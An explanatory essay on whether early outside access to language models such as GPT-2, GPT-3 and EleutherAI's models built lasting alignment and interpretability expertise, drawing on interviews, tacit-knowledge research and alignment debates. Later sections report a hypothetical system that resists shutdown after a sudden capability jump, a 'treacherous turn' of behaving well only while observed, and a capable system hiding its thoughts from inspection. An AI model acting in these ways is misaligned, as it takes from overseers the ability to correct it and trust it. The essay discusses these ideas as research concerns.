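# Did early access to open language models build expertise for alignment and interpretability research?

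## What researchers could use, when, and what the claim says

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it. Between 2019 and 2023, people outside the companies that built them gained access to several of these models. Students, academics and hobbyists ran GPT-2 on their own or borrowed hardware, sent text to GPT-3 through a restricted-access service, and later downloaded GPT-J, Pythia and LLaMA. Some of them later researched how to make AI systems safe. A common claim is that the early practice trained them, and that the skills they gained on weak models later helped with research on far more capable ones. This is plausible, but it combines four separate claims, and a person can consistently accept the first and doubt the last.

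### Models, weights and the research in question

A language model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). A user can generate continuous prose by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities and adding it to the passage. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. Training adjusts the weights over billions of words to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-3, which followed in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

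A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so getting useful work out of it takes some skill. One standard technique with GPT-3 was to put a worked example in the input. For instance, the input might contain a line asking for a translation from English to French, one translated pair, and then the word "cheese". The most likely continuation should then be "fromage".

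Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, alter it, and read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. With a query service, often called an API (application programming interface), the weights stay on the company's servers, and users send text and get text back. Query services, application-only programmes and staged releases count as semi-open access.

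Alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. This second field was tiny at the start of the period. About ten of the 1,449 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference for 2019 were on interpretability, according to an analysis cited in Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI laboratories share their work.

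### From GPT-2 to LLaMA

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because its staff worried that people would use the model to flood the internet with fake text. It released larger versions in stages, with the second-largest, at 774 million weights, out by August and the largest in November. In the meantime, OpenAI let four outside groups work with the bigger versions under contract, on topics it had approved, such as bias in the outputs and detecting machine-written text.

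Researchers without access to the full GPT-2 waited for OpenAI to release it or built their own version. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), but he expected a copy to appear online within a few months. Two graduate students at Brown University posted a model of the same size in August, and the software company Salesforce posted a slightly larger one in September. The public could download a rough equivalent of the full GPT-2 about three months before OpenAI released the original.

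GPT-3 was much harder to copy. Training it took over 100 times as much computation, and the model would not fit on a single graphics processor. OpenAI opened a paid query service in June 2020 and required users to get approval until November 2021. Other companies built products on the service. One of these, the text adventure game AI Dungeon, let players type more or less what they liked to GPT-3 without getting approval from OpenAI.

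The main open alternative came from EleutherAI, an online collective that formed in July 2020 to replicate GPT-3 in public. It released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, then GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion weights, and GPT-3 had almost nine times as many. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models it designed for studying how models change during training. Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for it that same year, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week.

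| When | Model | Who could get in | Query | Retrain | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Nov 2019 | GPT-2 | Anyone, for the sizes already out; four partner groups for the larger ones | Yes | Yes, for sizes already out | Yes, for sizes already out |
| From June 2020 | GPT-3 query service | Approved applicants; from Nov 2021 anyone in a supported country | Yes | From Dec 2021, on OpenAI's servers | No |
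| 2020 | AI Dungeon | Players of the game | Yes, inside a story | No | No |
| 2021 | GPT-Neo, GPT-J | Anyone with the hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feb 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | Anyone with the hardware, of which it needed more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | Pythia | Anyone with the hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes, including saved copies from during training |
| Feb 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers; after the leak, in practice anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

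The yes-or-no entries are coarse. By default, a user of OpenAI's service could see the five likeliest next tokens with their probabilities, and could apply to see more. OpenAI later added fine-tuning, where the user uploads examples and OpenAI retrains a copy of the model on them, and embeddings, which are numerical summaries from just before the final prediction. None of this gave users the weights. Open-weight releases also differ from one another. Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a United States Senate forum, stresses that anyone can search the training data of EleutherAI's models to check whether an impressive output is new or copied. She directs EleutherAI and was asking for public funding of open research, but that doesn't affect the technical point. One language researcher complained to Shevlane that GPT-3's hidden dataset made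 this check impossible.

### How the limits worked in practice

Shevlane's 42 interviews with 37 people, held between 2019 and 2021, are the best record of how researchers experienced these arrangements, but they have clear limits. He found many of his interviewees through bulk emails to conference authors, most of whom never replied, and he suspects that those who did were unusually interested in AI risk or publication. Some of the interviews were about ethics rules at conferences, and all of them predate Pythia and LLaMA. Shevlane was studying how laboratories control the spread of their models, so he learned about people's skills only in passing.

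The complaint about GPT-2 was that partnering with OpenAI gave researchers too little to work with. Rowan Zellers, at the University of Washington, recalled that OpenAI had offered his group a demonstration version of the second- or third-largest model, without the weights or any control over how it selected words. His colleagues concluded that they could not do research on it. They trained their own model, Grover, on news articles, starting in April 2019 and publishing in late May. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 at first but had failed to get it from OpenAI.

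Access to GPT-3 was broader and much more haphazard than you would expect from a formal approval process. Shevlane got access after asking someone at OpenAI for an interview. One researcher complained on Twitter that everybody else seemed to have access, and the next day thanked OpenAI's chief technology officer for it. Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate with no account, found a doctoral student who would run his prompts and send back the results. He used them to write a blog, and one post reached the top of a popular technology forum. Any list of approved users will therefore miss some of the people who were practising with the model.

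Researchers with access to GPT-3 tested it on school mathematics, measured how truthfully it answered questions, documented an anti-Muslim bias, and investigated why examples in a prompt help. They also had to ration their use of the model. A language researcher whom Shevlane calls Frankie described a student who had to choose which experiments to run on the largest model before the monthly quota reset. Outside researchers could not change the model's weights, remove layers, or look at its activations, as an OpenAI employee called "Robin" in the dissertation noted in March 2021. Robin thought these limits mattered less than they seemed to, because people doing low-level interpretability still had so much to learn from small models.

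Hardware limited the use of open weights. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, said users constantly complained that they could not run even its 2.7-billion-parameter model, and he put the equipment for a GPT-3-sized one at hundreds of thousands of dollars. When Shevlane suggested that a query service might in some ways be more open, Leahy agreed. It probably was more open for someone who wanted to study a model's behaviour and had only a laptop.

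### Four links

The claim that early access built expertise for alignment and interpretability needs all of the following to be true.

1. Access: people outside the developing companies could use these models in ways that matter for research.
2. Skill: using them made those people better at something.
3. Transfer: the skill they gained on one model or task helped them do better on a different one, in particular on later and more capable systems.
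4. Head start: the expertise would not have arisen as soon without the early access.

Access is the easiest part of the claim to establish. Release dates, licence terms and the operations each arrangement permitted settle most of it, and the table above is already fairly good evidence. Usage figures add less. Biderman reports that hundreds of researchers used EleutherAI's first three large models, and EleutherAI counts over 100 million downloads of its models in all. The download count is less informative about how many people used the models, because a single automated process can make many downloads.

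Skill is harder to assess, partly because "expertise" can mean different things. Here it means skill and judgement that people hold, such as a sense of which experiment is worth running or when a strange answer is only a quirk of the prompt. It does not include published findings or shared software. A researcher can read the paper on GPT-3's truthfulness and use its questions without ever having used GPT-3. If the field moved faster as a result, that is a benefit of access, but it is not evidence that access trained anyone.

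In 2019, as an undergraduate in Germany, Leahy spent about 200 hours on his first project, an attempt to reproduce GPT-2 with OpenAI's published code and free computing time from Google. By his own account, he had never used a model of that type before and had basically never used the programming library. The result was well below the real GPT-2, and he decided not to release it after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him that laboratories should be able to hold models back without others undercutting them. The model was therefore of almost no use to other people, but building it may have taught him a lot. Zellers, who knew the work, thought that Leahy had got nearly everything right and had mainly used too little data. Leahy learned by rebuilding a model he could not download, as did the Grover team and the Brown students, which complicates the simple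 claim that access built expertise. People without access to a model can also gain practice by trying to rebuild it, at least if they can find the computers.

Good evidence of skill would compare people before and after practice, or compare those who practised with similar people who did not. The closest example in Shevlane's interviews is an account of OpenAI's staff trying to get GPT-3 to write programs, and outside users then getting much better results from the same model by writing better prompts. That looks like skill, but many outsiders were trying many prompts, and some would have found good ones by luck. Leahy's remark that two junior researchers outside OpenAI were probably the best GPT-3 users in the world is an informed but untested opinion.

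Evidence of transfer would be people with early practice outperforming comparable newcomers on a system new to both groups. Testimony that the old experience feels useful is weaker evidence, since people are poor judges of where their abilities came from. Frankie, one of Shevlane's interviewees, thought that many questions about smaller models stop mattering past a certain scale, and that GPT-3 had made a whole class of papers on custom designs for single tasks redundant. Someone who had spent five years getting good at such designs presumably found some of that skill no longer useful. Another interviewee, Robin, thought there was still plenty to learn from small models, which is more hopeful for interpretability. Both views can be right if some skills remain useful after a jump in scale and others don't. Transfer would then have to be assessed separately for each skill.

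The head start is an amount of time, and it helps to write it down. Suppose that a person gains access at date A and needs a period L to become competent. Without the early access the same person would have started at a later date A′ and needed a period L′. The head start is then

(A′ + L′) − (A + L).

If learning takes equally long in both cases, the head start equals the gap between the two dates. But later learners tend to have better software and written guides, so L′ may well be shorter than L, which shortens the head start by the difference. Leahy's 200 hours come to five working weeks. If a student in 2022 could have learned the same things in two weeks, starting in 2019 gave Leahy a head start of three years minus three weeks on that skill. If a skill took three years to work out starting in 2019, but a good course could teach it in three months in 2022, the head start would be only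 three months.

The size of A′ − A depends on which releases one assumes never happened. If OpenAI had never released the full GPT-2, researchers would still have had the Brown replica in August 2019, and the loss of access would have been slight. If nobody had released an open-weight model of this kind until 2023, the gap would have been about four years, though researchers would still have had BERT, an earlier language model that Google released in 2018. People who disagree about whether early release mattered are sometimes assuming different alternatives. Evidence on the head start has to come from comparing researchers who had early access with people who learned by another route, or from moments when access opened for some researchers but not others.

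### Access and early access

This last link is the easiest to overlook, because much of the evidence for the claim shows only that access is useful. A project Leahy described to Shevlane is an example of such evidence. His group trained small classifiers, for traits such as funniness or rudeness, on the activations of one layer of a GPT model at a time. The classifiers did better with each deeper layer until the last, where performance collapsed. The second-to-last layer carried the most usable information about meaning. Nobody could have run this study through OpenAI's service, which did not provide the activations of the different layers.

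So advocates of open release can fairly say that the finding required access to weights, but that doesn't mean the access had to come in 2021. The same study would have worked on Pythia in 2023, and the open-weight version of GPT-2 would have supported something like it in late 2019. The earlier date gave Leahy's group roughly two more years of practice at reading activations before Pythia came out. Whether that gave them a lasting lead depends on how fast a newcomer in 2023 could catch up, which the study doesn't measure.

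## Why practice with weaker models might build lasting skill, and why it might not

By 2023 a newcomer could read about earlier work on activations and download software to continue it. If Leahy's group still had a lead, its members must have learned something in the extra two years that newcomers couldn't get from papers and software. The main candidates are a feel for how models behave, better judgement about what to study, familiarity with tools and routines, and a circle of people to work with. Alignment researchers argued for practising with weaker models in 2021 and 2022, mostly by reasoning about what ought to help. Older research on how scientists and students learn gives their argument some support, but also gives reasons to doubt that the skills last.

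### Know-how that papers leave out

In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new kind of gas laser called the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design early in 1970, and physicists were publishing on it steadily. Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that had a working laser. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

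Secrecy explains some of this, since the universities saw each other as competitors. But the laboratories with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which a British group found impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Other details mattered more than a diagram would suggest. Builders who followed the circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. This made one lead too long, and the laser wouldn't fire. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

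In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on in person but cannot, or do not, put into formulas, diagrams or instructions. An expert may leave out a detail that the learner doesn't know to ask about, or a visitor may copy a habit from the host without either of them noticing that the experiment depends on it. Work with language models plausibly produced habits of the second kind. For example, GPT-3's tokens usually include the space before a word, so a prompt that ended in a stray space tended to get a worse continuation. A regular user could learn to avoid the stray space without knowing why it mattered.

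This is good evidence that some people in a new field need long practice, but much weaker evidence that everybody does. Somebody who had already built the simpler TEA laser could build another in a few days. In the sapphire case, physicists in Glasgow were trying to repeat Russian measurements of how long a crystal rings when struck, which no Western laboratory had matched in about 20 years. They succeeded in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Moscow colleague, with months of failure in between. One of them then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins also describes how a craft becomes routine, for example when somebody builds the hard part into a ready-made device. A software library that extracts a model's activations does this for a student who has never written the code.

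Lasers are also an imperfect comparison because everyone who downloads a model gets the same weights, so getting the apparatus to work is mainly a problem for people who train their own models. Leahy's rebuilding of GPT-2 is much closer to the laser case than an afternoon of prompting is. A laser builder also finds out at once whether the laser works, while someone who thinks they understand GPT-3 gets no such clear signal and could practise for a year while picking up false beliefs about it. Collins says he picked a case unusually well suited to illustrating his thesis, so we can't infer from it how much of the knowledge in an ordinary field is tacit.

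He also argued that people acquire tacit knowledge much as they learn a language, so it makes little sense to ask them when and from whom they got it. Citations don't show this either, because they track what somebody wrote down. Interviews and paper counts could therefore miss real benefits of early access, though missing evidence isn't a sign of hidden skill.

### Watching a model to learn what to study

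Buck Shlegeris, of the alignment organisation Redwood Research, came closest to the claim about expertise in May 2022, when he proposed that more people spend months getting to know language models purely by observing what they do. He compared this to psychology, and interpretability to neuroscience. He suggested writing a lot of text with a model's help, changing a passage to see how the model's predictions shift, and looking for natural-looking text that makes it do something very strange. He also suggested small experiments, preferably on models of several sizes, such as checking whether a model correctly completes "Grass is green, egg yolk is".

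An interpretability researcher needs a behaviour to explain, and the work is much easier if they already have an idea of how the model produces it. Someone who has watched the model for months can suggest behaviours worth explaining and rule out explanations that don't fit other things it does. Shlegeris, who was then working mostly with the smallest, 12-layer GPT-2, said he would find such a person very helpful.

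He had two other uses in mind. Prompt design is fiddly, and Redwood would have liked to consult an outsider about it during one of its projects. He also thought that people who knew models well could find inputs that lead models to behave badly. Researchers could use these inputs to demonstrate a danger, or retrain the model on them so that it stops responding that way. He thought this should be one of the methods for preventing deception by AI systems, but he wouldn't have relied on it alone.

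All of this is a forecast from someone who wanted to work with such people, and he didn't compare experienced observers with newcomers. The forecast is also fairly modest. He called the plan "weird but good" and said only that it wouldn't shock him if "AI psychologist" became an important occupation in which a big head start gave people an advantage. He thought that knowing some machine learning would help a little but wasn't very important. The practice he described doesn't require model weights, so a query service would be enough for most of it. And if people can become useful in a few months, someone who starts three years late can be useful a few months after starting, at least with the models available then.

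### Tools, routines and people to work with

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was more interested in how researchers train models. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) starts with the example of health advice. GPT-3 had learned a great deal about symptoms and remedies and could perhaps give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But by default, it continued the text as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted researchers to work on getting the model to give its best advice, and on checking whether they had succeeded, when it had more relevant knowledge than the people supervising it.

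In one way of setting this up, which she called sandwiching, expert programmers first train a model to write short functions, using their own examples and judgements. The researchers then try to reach the same performance with supervisors who can't program, who might get help from other models or split the problem into smaller parts. They compare the result with the experts' version to see how close they have come. The setup reproduces, on a small scale, the situation that worries alignment researchers, where no human is expert enough to check the system's work.

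Cotra expected such projects to leave behind "practical know-how and infrastructure". Researchers have to decide whom to hire as judges, how to train them, what to ask them, how to combine their answers and how to catch their mistakes. She guessed that details like these would affect how well later alignment methods worked. She thought people would eventually develop most of the know-how and infrastructure anyway, but that having it sooner and in better shape could be valuable. The know-how includes a feel for when judges have misunderstood a question, and the infrastructure includes shared software, such as a platform for collecting judgements.

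Her essay makes a stronger case for practice than for open access. She noted that this kind of work had only just become possible, and mostly inside industrial laboratories. She wanted projects to start from models with far more than a billion weights, so a hobbyist playing with GPT-2 in 2019 was not doing what she recommended. She also guessed that a strong software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months and start contributing. She meant this as encouragement, but it implies that people who started early can't have a very long lead in basic competence. Their lead in judgement could be longer, since she thought the people leading the projects would need research taste.

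The remaining mechanism is a network of contacts, and Collins's laser builders are again the most concrete evidence for it. He counted twelve transfers of information that laboratories had used in building their early lasers. Six followed earlier exchanges about other equipment, five involved some direct or indirect acquaintance, and only one began with a letter to strangers. One link existed because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of somebody in another department of the source laboratory. Nearly every laboratory preferred to give information to people who had something to offer in return. Practice therefore taught people the skill and also gave them something to offer in these exchanges, from which they learned more.

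Early access could have worked this way for EleutherAI's volunteers, who had models to compare notes on. According to a review by Taber (2013), Collins argued in a later book that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any individual. If a research community is like this, the group could keep its know-how even as individual members' tricks went out of date. But the same people might have found each other through another project.

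Cotra pointed out that when almost nobody works in an area, newcomers have no mentors and employers have nobody experienced to hire. Early learners can become those mentors, so later learners need less time. This shrinks the early learners' lead over newcomers, but the field gets competent people sooner. Comparing only individual careers would make this benefit look like a loss.

### Why start before models are dangerous

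EleutherAI defended its plan to release a GPT-3-like model in 2021, and much of the defence was about timing. It argued that some important safety research needs large pretrained models because certain abilities, such as improving when a prompt contains a few worked examples, become noticeable only at scale. It also argued that interpretability research in particular needs the model itself. The group took seriously the possibility that the first AI system to transform society would be little more than a scaled-up transformer, the network design behind the GPT models.

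GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not catastrophically dangerous. The group reasoned that researchers could therefore study large models safely for a time, and should do so before more powerful ones arrived. It would not have released a model with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. A commenter explaining EleutherAI's position under an essay by Hobbhahn and Räuker argued more cautiously that there was a significant chance that alignment research required access to large language models to have any hope of carrying over to human-level AI.

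This is a decent argument for expecting findings, but it offers little evidence about whether people would build expertise, since the best outcome the commenter had in mind was a new alignment technique. The size requirement is also debatable for interpretability, if Shevlane's interviewee Robin was right about how much researchers could still learn from small models.

EleutherAI's account of the risks is also in some tension with its account of the benefits. It held that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release came from publishing the paper, because the paper showed that a simple method worked. Well-funded groups would soon have similar models anyway, and several already did. But if so, some safety researchers would soon have had access to such models through those groups. EleutherAI's release therefore matters most for people whom those groups would have shut out, the "low-resource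 researchers" it said it wanted to help, and the benefit depends on how many of them had no other access to such models.

Cotra had a related reason for starting early. Alignment researchers worry about a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well during training because it is being observed, then causes serious harm once it no longer needs to behave. She admitted that her proposed projects weren't designed to uncover this, but she thought it fairly likely that weaker models would show milder forms of treachery first, and that people with experience of how models learn could look for them. If so, early work could give researchers practice with treachery while it was still too mild to kill anyone.

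### Disagreement over what to practise

In early March 2021, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commented on a draft of Cotra's essay. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Cotra had written in the draft that she expected MIRI to think the work unpromising or harmful, but she changed the passage after reading Yudkowsky's comments.

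Yudkowsky said he agreed with two paragraphs of the draft, which argued that engineers make progress by building prototypes, and that it is better to meet serious problems while researchers have time to study them and models are too weak to do catastrophic harm. But he worried about how far behind the field was.

He preferred work on internals. GPT-3 contained a great store of medical knowledge, he wrote, but nobody knew where that knowledge was or how to make the model apply it. He was more hopeful about any method that tried to find it than about methods that adjust a black box from outside. If superhuman systems were still this opaque, he expected everybody to die immediately. But he didn't think inspection would be enough. It might give a few warnings, which people in a race would ignore, and a capable enough system could hide its thoughts from the instruments.

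Cotra had left open whether a single clean method might align models at every scale, including highly superintelligent ones. "It's not possible," Yudkowsky replied. "Not for us, anyways." He allowed that a textbook from the future might contain a simple solution that works, but he claimed nobody would find it in time, because machine learning researchers had taken decades to replace one simple component of neural networks with a better one. He was also wary of assuming that a successful sandwiching method would keep working. It might have worked only because the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or because the experiment put little pressure on the method. He wanted researchers to list conditions like these when they reported a success.

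Evan Hubinger, the other MIRI commenter, also favoured work on internals, and thought that making language models transparent was the most valuable direction within standard machine-learning research. He mainly worried that people would learn the wrong things from Cotra's plan. Getting GPT-3 to give really good medical advice, he argued, takes a lot of engineering specific to medicine rather than alignment, whereas someone working directly on truthful answers could try many techniques quickly. He was also less convinced by her point about know-how, which he thought would probably come by default.

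Cotra answered that a focus on honesty would draw people towards errors that anybody can spot, whereas the interesting case is a model that knows more than its supervisors. Hubinger said this made him more convinced, although he still worried about a lot of useless product engineering. They agreed on a good example, an OpenAI project that trained a model to summarise Reddit posts using human judgements of its summaries. It was open-ended research on getting a model to be helpful, and nobody had tried to turn it into a product.

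So neither Yudkowsky nor Hubinger was arguing against working with GPT-3. If Hubinger was right, two people could spend the same number of hours with it and learn very different amounts about alignment, depending on what they were trying to do, so usage figures would be a poor guide to expertise. Yudkowsky's preference also makes the type of access more important, because outside users could not look inside GPT-3 for its medical knowledge.

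### If alignment fails when capabilities jump

In 2022 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave a reason to think that success with weak models might be misleading. *A central AI alignment problem* predicts that at some point an AI system will become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn". He argues that the system's abilities will carry over to the new situations, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not.

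His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and so produced drives like hunger and sexual desire, which served reproduction well enough in the environment where they evolved. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproductive fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They invented contraception, and they still eat good food because they enjoy it.

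Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains systems in many games and simulations. It teaches them to follow goals stated in English, to let operators shut them down and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system suddenly becomes much more capable. It still avoids wishful thinking, because accurate reasoning helps with almost any goal and many kinds of training reinforce it. But it stops accepting shutdown, because it can now achieve more of almost anything by staying on. Soares sees a strong pull towards good reasoning in general, but no equally strong pull towards the goals that developers want.

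If Soares is right, practice on weaker models has a serious gap. The OpenMind researchers have years of experience and excellent results, but none of it has tested whether their methods survive the leap he expects. Their experience could even leave them worse off by making them confident. But his argument is about methods and the properties of systems, and it doesn't follow that people's skills would be worthless. Soares sees alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, made harder because people must master it before they have spent much time working with generally intelligent machines. He says that technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind about the leap. In a follow-up essay, he reviews current research proposals, explains why he thinks the problem is neglected, and mentions some proposals he finds promising.

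Some of Soares's critics thought that a government or other large organisation would have a slightly weaker system first, which would stop any one AI system from taking control of the future. Others replied that natural selection is a poor guide to what deliberate designers can do, or that humans pulled ahead of other animals because of culture, which already exists for AI systems to use. Soares answers the first objection by pointing to how abruptly humans outstripped other species, and then declines to argue further. He also acknowledges that his view is inconvenient because most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late.

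Later discussion broke the scenario into parts. An explainer, *What is the "sharp left turn"?*, lists three claims behind it, one of which is that previously successful alignment techniques fail during the transition. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a reply by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues separates the spread of capabilities from the spread of goals and leaves open which alignment properties are fragile. A more recent review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision AI systems will have, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

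Whether expertise lasts depends a great deal on whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. If it is gradual, people who learned on one generation of models can correct their habits on the next. After a sudden leap, they would have to apply old lessons to models quite unlike any they had practised on, perhaps with no chance to learn from mistakes. Soares gives a reason to fear a sudden leap, but one evolutionary history is weak evidence of how AI will develop.

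### Near and far transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between similar situations, from far transfer, between situations that look very different. A mechanic who repairs a new engine much like older ones shows near transfer, while a chess player who applies the game's principles to business shows far transfer. Some researchers doubt that much transfer happens at all. Detterman (1993) argued that people don't regularly apply what they have learned to new situations. Part of the disagreement is about what "transfer" means. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of educational studies from 2003 to 2009, many of which never defined the term.

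Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute a century of inconclusive argument about transfer to comparisons between unlike cases. They propose nine dimensions for describing a case of transfer. Three concern what the person learned: the type of skill (such as a fixed procedure or a general principle), the kind of improvement expected, and how much the person has to remember and recognise unaided. The other six concern how far the new situation is from the old one in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting (alone or in a group) and format (such as written or spoken). A case can be near on some dimensions and far on others, so they think it is misguided to look for one number for how well far transfer works.

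A researcher who spent 2019 and 2020 with GPT-2 might now study a 2026 agent, a program in which a trained assistant model carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. The work still mostly involves reading text at a computer. Its purpose and social setting may have changed more, perhaps from a solitary hobby to a job on a team that checks systems before release. About six years have passed, but the gap is much shorter for someone who kept working on each new model. The subject has changed the most, because GPT-2 continued text, while an agent follows instructions and acts, and one mistake can affect everything it does afterwards. The researcher also has to remember old lessons and recognize which ones apply without being told, which is hard.

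Barnett and Ceci did not study language models, but their dimensions suggest predictions for particular skills.

| Skill | What the person learned | Expected use on a 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a prompt that a base model will continue usefully | A procedure | Little, because an agent takes plain instructions |
| Knowing one model's quirks | Facts about that model | Almost none |
| Telling a real inability from a bad prompt | A principle, with some procedures | Considerable, though long tasks offer more ways to be wrong |
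| Reading activations | Procedures and principles | Good, if the researcher has the weights and the network design is similar |
| Collecting and checking human judgements | Procedures and principles | Good, until the work becomes too hard for the judges to assess |
| Changing one thing at a time and repeating the test | A principle | Good |
| Following actions across a long task with tools | Hardly anything, since GPT-2 only continued text | Researchers have to learn it afresh |

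The case for early access is strongest for skills that people could hardly have learned without language models and that still work on later ones. Reading activations is a good candidate, and so is judging whether a model lacks an ability or the prompt has failed to bring it out. More general skills should carry over best, but they aren't necessarily the best evidence for early access. Changing one thing at a time is as useful on an agent as it was on GPT-2, for example, but biologists learn it too. Knowledge of GPT-2's quirks required access to GPT-2, and it is now nearly useless. *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989) makes the general point that rapid technological change often penalises people with narrow skills.

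Old habits can also do harm. Someone who spent a year watching GPT-2 produce alarming nonsense learned, correctly, that it meant very little, and might now be too quick to dismiss an alarming action by an agent. Psychologists call this negative transfer. It usually causes trouble only early on, because learners correct it as they gain experience in the new area. Researchers who move from one model to the next and find out when they are wrong should be able to correct their habits in the same way, but they may not get the chance if Soares's sudden leap happens.

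## Where the people of the early open-model community went

If practice with early models built lasting skill, some of the people who practised most should have gone on to alignment or interpretability research. EleutherAI is the obvious group to check, because its volunteers trained and repaired language models when few outsiders could, and they wrote a lot about themselves. Several, including all three founders, went into alignment. It is much harder to say what share of the group did so, or whether they would have done so anyway.

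### A hobby project and what it taught

EleutherAI began as a server on the chat platform Discord. Connor Leahy still had free computing time from Google after his GPT-2 project, and he, Sid Black, Leo Gao and a few others wanted to see how close to GPT-3 they could get with it. EleutherAI (2021) wrote in its first retrospective that they didn't expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had nothing better to do.

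Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), five people from EleutherAI, report in the workshop paper *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from outside machine learning. The group had no formal membership, and anyone could join its server, read almost everything and offer to help. The five had seen people with little background in computer science and no research experience become core contributors or lead projects within weeks. They call this anecdotal, and they were recommending their own way of working. If they are right, the work did build skill, but so quickly that people who started later could soon have caught up.

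Much of what the volunteers learned was engineering. Before training GPT-NeoX-20B, they spent two weeks of trial and error on the network connecting the processors. They also forgot to plan storage for the copies of the model they wanted to keep from throughout its training, and the run crashed whenever nobody remembered to move old copies off the full disk. EleutherAI later promised these copies to anyone who asked, but by early 2023 it had received no serious requests. In December 2022 it posted the first Pythia models, also meant for studying how models change during training, and two papers cited them within a week. Releasing a model therefore doesn't mean that anybody will practise on it, and usage may depend a lot on how well the release suits a particular kind of research.

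When the volunteers tested the finished model, they learned something more useful to alignment researchers, which was that a benchmark score can depend heavily on how the test is marked. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for language models, with answers labelled from "a" to "d". The recommended way to mark it is to check which letter the model gives the highest probability. When the volunteers compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, scores rose by about as much as they would if the model grew from 6.7 billion to 175 billion weights. Anyone who has made this mistake will probably be slow to trust a single benchmark score on any later model. But EleutherAI also described the problem publicly, and its members built testing software that, by EleutherAI's own account, became the standard for open models, so a newcomer can now get much of the benefit without making the mistake.

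### How alignment became the main interest

EleutherAI's accounts of its early motives don't quite agree. In 2021 it wrote that safety research had always been a primary motivation. *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, a later post by the group, said that many core members had considered alignment important but that it "was not the primary focus", and that they mostly discussed it in one channel while working on other things. Both accounts could be true if members hoped their work would help with safety but spent their time building the models. The later account fits what EleutherAI produced somewhat better. By late 2022 the group had released several large models, a dataset, testing software and blog posts on alignment, but its interpretability research was still unpublished, as Phang and colleagues noted.

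Interest in alignment grew as the group did, and the single channel became many. Members ran an interpretability reading group where they invited authors to present their papers, and they adapted an introductory alignment course by Richard Ngo for newcomers. Some won prizes or honourable mentions in a contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model's answers to reflect the information it has learned. This was one of the few times outsiders judged the members' alignment work. But the contest was largely theoretical, and people could enter without having run a model, so the prizes are better evidence for the value of discussion on the server than for the value of access to weights.

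By 2022 much of EleutherAI's leadership was mainly interested in alignment, and the founders left to work on it full time. Leahy and Black started the company Conjecture, and Gao joined OpenAI. EleutherAI nearly collapsed. By its own account, people left for more active places, the server became quieter, and that led more people to leave. Some members wondered whether the group was finished. Stella Biderman, who later became its director, concluded that it is extremely hard to keep people when you teach them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then ask them to work for free.

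Her remark is some of the better evidence that the practice produced skill, since other organisations were willing to pay for that skill. But they were often paying for the ability to build and run large models, which is just as useful to a company with no interest in alignment. She was also explaining why EleutherAI needed to become an institute that paid salaries.

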